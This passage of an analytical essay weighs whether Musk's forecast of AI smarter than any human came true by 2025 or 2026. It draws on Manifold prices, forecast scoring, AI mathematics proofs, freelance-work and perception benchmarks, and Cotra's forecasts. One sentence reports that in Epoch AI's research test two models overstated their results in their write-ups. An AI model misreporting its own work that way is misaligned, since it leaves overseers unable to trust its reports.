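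RemNi's question required a public announcement, and the leading companies made none. A comparable Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI*, resolved No. A smaller developer could in theory have met RemNi's terms, but the price of the next question in the series shows that this almost certainly did not happen. Any system announced before 2026 was also announced before 2027, so a YES for the earlier deadline would have guaranteed a YES for the later one. In May 2026 the later question was still open on Manifold at 3%, so the moderators had clearly not accepted that AGI arrived in 2025. No saved copy shows their formal resolution or any protest against it.

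The result of SneakySly's question is less certain, because the last saved copy predates the poll by more than two weeks. The much smaller Manifold market that repeats an AGI poll every year offers a hint. As of April 2026, none of its polls had produced a YES majority, and 2025 stood at 3%. However, only six people had traded on it, and its voters may not have agreed with SneakySly's about a "generally educated human".

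A standard score for a probability forecast is its squared error, (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If SneakySly's question resolved NO, the February price of 57% scores 0.325 and the December price of 7% scores 0.005. If voters said YES, the scores are 0.185 and 0.865, and selling in the autumn was a costly mistake.

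On the every-task reading, Musk's claim had not come true by the end of 2025. The even chance attributed to him in 2024 therefore has a squared error of 0.25. A 5% forecast, matching the April 2025 price in RemNi's market, would have a squared error of 0.0025, a hundredth as large, but it would have had the benefit of another year's evidence about AI.

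## The end-of-2026 deadline and the evidence so far

Musk's "within two years" ends on 31 December 2026 at the latest, which was 25 days away on 6 December. The probability on the most similar Manifold question, RemNi's on AGI before 2027, fell from 19% in April 2025 to 3% in May 2026, when its price was last saved. Most of the year's important AI results came after May.

### What bettors expected of 2026

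The Manifold page that cites Musk's claim about 2026, *AI Singularity (props)*, takes bets on whether AI companies will officially announce before 2027 that they have achieved AGI, not on whether AI will be smarter than the smartest human. On 9 May 2026, bettors gave xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic a 14% chance each, and Google DeepMind 12%. Two months earlier, all four had been at 12%. Only 11 people had traded on the page by May, for a total of Ṁ2,800, so one modest bet could have moved any of these probabilities.

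If the four announcements were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.86³ × 0.88, or 44%. They probably aren't independent, since one company's announcement would put pressure on the others to follow. The prices alone are consistent with anything from 14%, if the announcements overlapped as much as possible, to 54%, if at most one company would make one. In an undated report, The Information gave similar odds for a single company from Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money: an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI "next year".

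These options depend on announcements rather than ability, and the AI program that manages the Manifold page ruled that each company's own definition of AGI applies. OpenAI's definition covers systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so a system could meet it and still do worse than people at the rest. One other option concerns ability. It depends on whether the top score on a creative-writing leaderboard, which was about 1936 in March, passes 2000, and it stood at 57% in May. But the leaderboard rates AI models against one another, so even a YES wouldn't show that any of them writes better than people.

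Bettors were much more confident about mathematics. On 16 June, in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, they gave AI a 99% chance of scoring at least 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, and a 98.9% chance of doing so on the fourth and hardest tier. The best scores the previous December had been 40.7% and 18.8%. These odds are compatible with the 3% for AGI, because RemNi's definition also requires a system to learn from experience, which a mathematics test does not measure.

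The same page has an option on that ability, which requires a model that can remember facts and skills over a long period "like a human". A trader has said it is unclear how anyone would know whether a model can do this. The creator plans to resolve the page's questions around 1 January 2027.

### Musk's statements in 2026

In January, Musk was still forecasting AGI within the year, but by summer he was giving later dates. In July he said AI might surpass human intelligence within five years, though he may have meant the intelligence of humanity as a whole (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). On 31 August he wrote on X that AI would "be able to do anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In September he extended the forecast to all fields, by the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By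 2028*).

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the 2024 forecast had not come true and that Musk had "quietly" pushed its date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus had also offered to bet a million dollars against the new forecast and again received no reply. His criticism is fair on the every-task reading. But on the one-person reading, the August forecast is harder to satisfy than the 2024 one, so Musk could consistently believe that AI had already overtaken every individual and would need another year to beat the best people at every digital task.

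He did not seem to believe that in October. In Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026), a Russian news report, he still spoke of AI surpassing most people as a future event, which implies that it had not yet surpassed the smartest person.

Five weeks later, on 22 November, Musk told the science communicator Liv Boeree on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," according to *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic. By his own 2025 definition of superintelligence, this meant his forecast had come true on the every-task reading, more than a month before the deadline. But he mentioned neither the forecast nor a test in his reply, and he was using the phrase loosely. He also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's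 self-driving software.

The reply doesn't meet the terms of the xAI option on the *props* page either. Those terms require a statement through an official company channel that xAI itself has achieved AGI.

### Mathematics

The best evidence for Musk's claim is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which work with AI produced in November 2026. The hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

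A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are impractical to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

These were among many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's successes did not come mainly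 from searching for them.

The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Even so, no individual mathematician comes close to this record, since the entire profession had never before resolved more than four of these problems in a year. This strongly supports the one-person reading. It supports the every-task reading much less, because an AI can be the best mathematician and still do worse than people at other tasks.

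### Tests on which AI still falls short

Paid work is one such area. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects was judged at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

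Fable was compared with working professionals, who are unlikely to be the best in the world. It fell short of that lower standard on 58.7% of the projects, which counts heavily against the every-task reading. The one-person reading gives a different result, because no single professional did all the projects. If the projects were spread evenly over ten professions, someone who could work to a professional standard in three of them would score about 30% and lose to Fable. Few people have mastered five professions, but someone who had would score about 50% and beat Fable.

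*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) compared AI with ordinary people using 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

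Someone defending Musk could reply that seeing is not an intellectual task, and Musk could have dismissed Marcus's mountain bike on similar grounds. That reply would still not account for about a quarter of the errors. The exam matters little on the one-person reading, because a person who never misreads a picture is hardly smarter overall than a system that proves famous conjectures.

Evidence from research is harder to dismiss, because research is plainly intellectual work and the comparison is with experts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

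The test was somewhat unfair to the models because Epoch AI chose a problem that people were known to have solved, and another good researcher given the same assignment might also have failed. Epoch AI also couldn't test the newest models cleanly because two of them already knew of the human method. Those two did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

### A 5% forecast and its mid-year review

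In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that there was a 5% chance of "top-human-expert dominating AI" by the end of the year. She meant a single system that could outdo the top specialist in every field at ambitious, long-running projects, at a similar cost and in a similar time. It would have to be better than Einstein at physics and Kissinger at statecraft. This is slightly stricter than the every-task reading, which an AI could satisfy by equaling the best human or by spending far more.

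Cotra thought such a system would most likely come about if AI took over AI research in mid-2026 and then improved itself very quickly. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. If that were the only route, her 5% and 10% forecasts would imply a 50% chance that automation in 2026 would produce an AI that beat every top expert before January. Epoch AI's result makes this route look unlikely this year, because it shows that models still struggled in October with a central part of AI research.

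She also chose ten less ambitious tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she found that, as of 13 August, AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving even its hardest problem. Claude Fable had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours.

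AI still couldn't do some other tasks. No AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish. She called this "very clearly far" from happening and blamed poor reliability and judgment. Nor had any AI made a long text adventure or visual novel as good as her favorites. She couldn't tell whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, because it seemed to have all the necessary abilities but she knew of no documented case.

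Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, though she overruled Fable's more optimistic assessment of the birthday party. She noted that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Fast progress on them is therefore weaker evidence about the messy, long-term goals in her 5% forecast, and she did not think it should automatically raise her odds on the extreme milestones. In August, she still thought an AI intelligence explosion could happen in 2026.

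### Marcus's list in late 2026

Marcus's list of things AI wouldn't do by the end of 2025 also works as a check on the later deadline. One item was learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released in 2026, is a better test of this than *Pokémon FireRed*, an old game that people have written about at length. Agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, according to Cotra's review in Planned Obsolescence. They had arguably learned the basics, but with the help of software built specially for that game, so the item is partly met at best.

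The criterion of "Nobel-caliber" discoveries comes closest to being fully met. Marcus could object that mathematics has no Nobel Prize and that he specified scientific discoveries, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least as great an achievement as most work that wins a Nobel.

The items on writing look unmet. In August, people told Cotra that AI agents couldn't explain their mathematics well enough to write a publishable paper alone, and she described the agents' writing as still poor, so they are a long way from a Pulitzer. For Oscar-caliber screenplays, the closest evidence is that no AI had yet made a festival-quality short film from a one-paragraph prompt, though that also requires animation and editing.

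Marcus also listed legal briefs and biographies without invented facts. In September 2026 he said that machines still make things up, but he gave no error rate. He also judged that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten challenges in his later bet with Brundage. He has a stake in that count, and he made it before the autumn's biggest proofs.

### Which resolution each reading supports

If AI has to be better at every task, the evidence on 6 December supports NO, because AI still did worse than ordinary professionals on more than half of the freelance projects. For a market to resolve YES, its creator would need a reason to exclude all of these failures, or new systems would have to overcome them within 25 days.

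The one-person reading supports YES if the deadline is the end of 2026 and mathematics and breadth of knowledge count heavily, because no person combines this year's mathematical results with professional-standard work across so many fields. A market creator could still defend NO by giving more weight to running long projects, learning on the job and reliability, where a capable person still has an advantage.

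YES is also easier to defend if "AI" can mean several systems together. Musk said "AI" without specifying one model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have produced important proofs. If a single system has to outdo each person, the market's creator could credit it only with its own results.

The exact deadline matters just as much. Counted strictly from the Tangen interview, it fell on 8 April 2026, before the Riemann proof, Fable's 41.3% and all 32 of the resolved problems in djbinder's count. A market creator using that date would have to exclude this evidence, which would make the case for YES much weaker.
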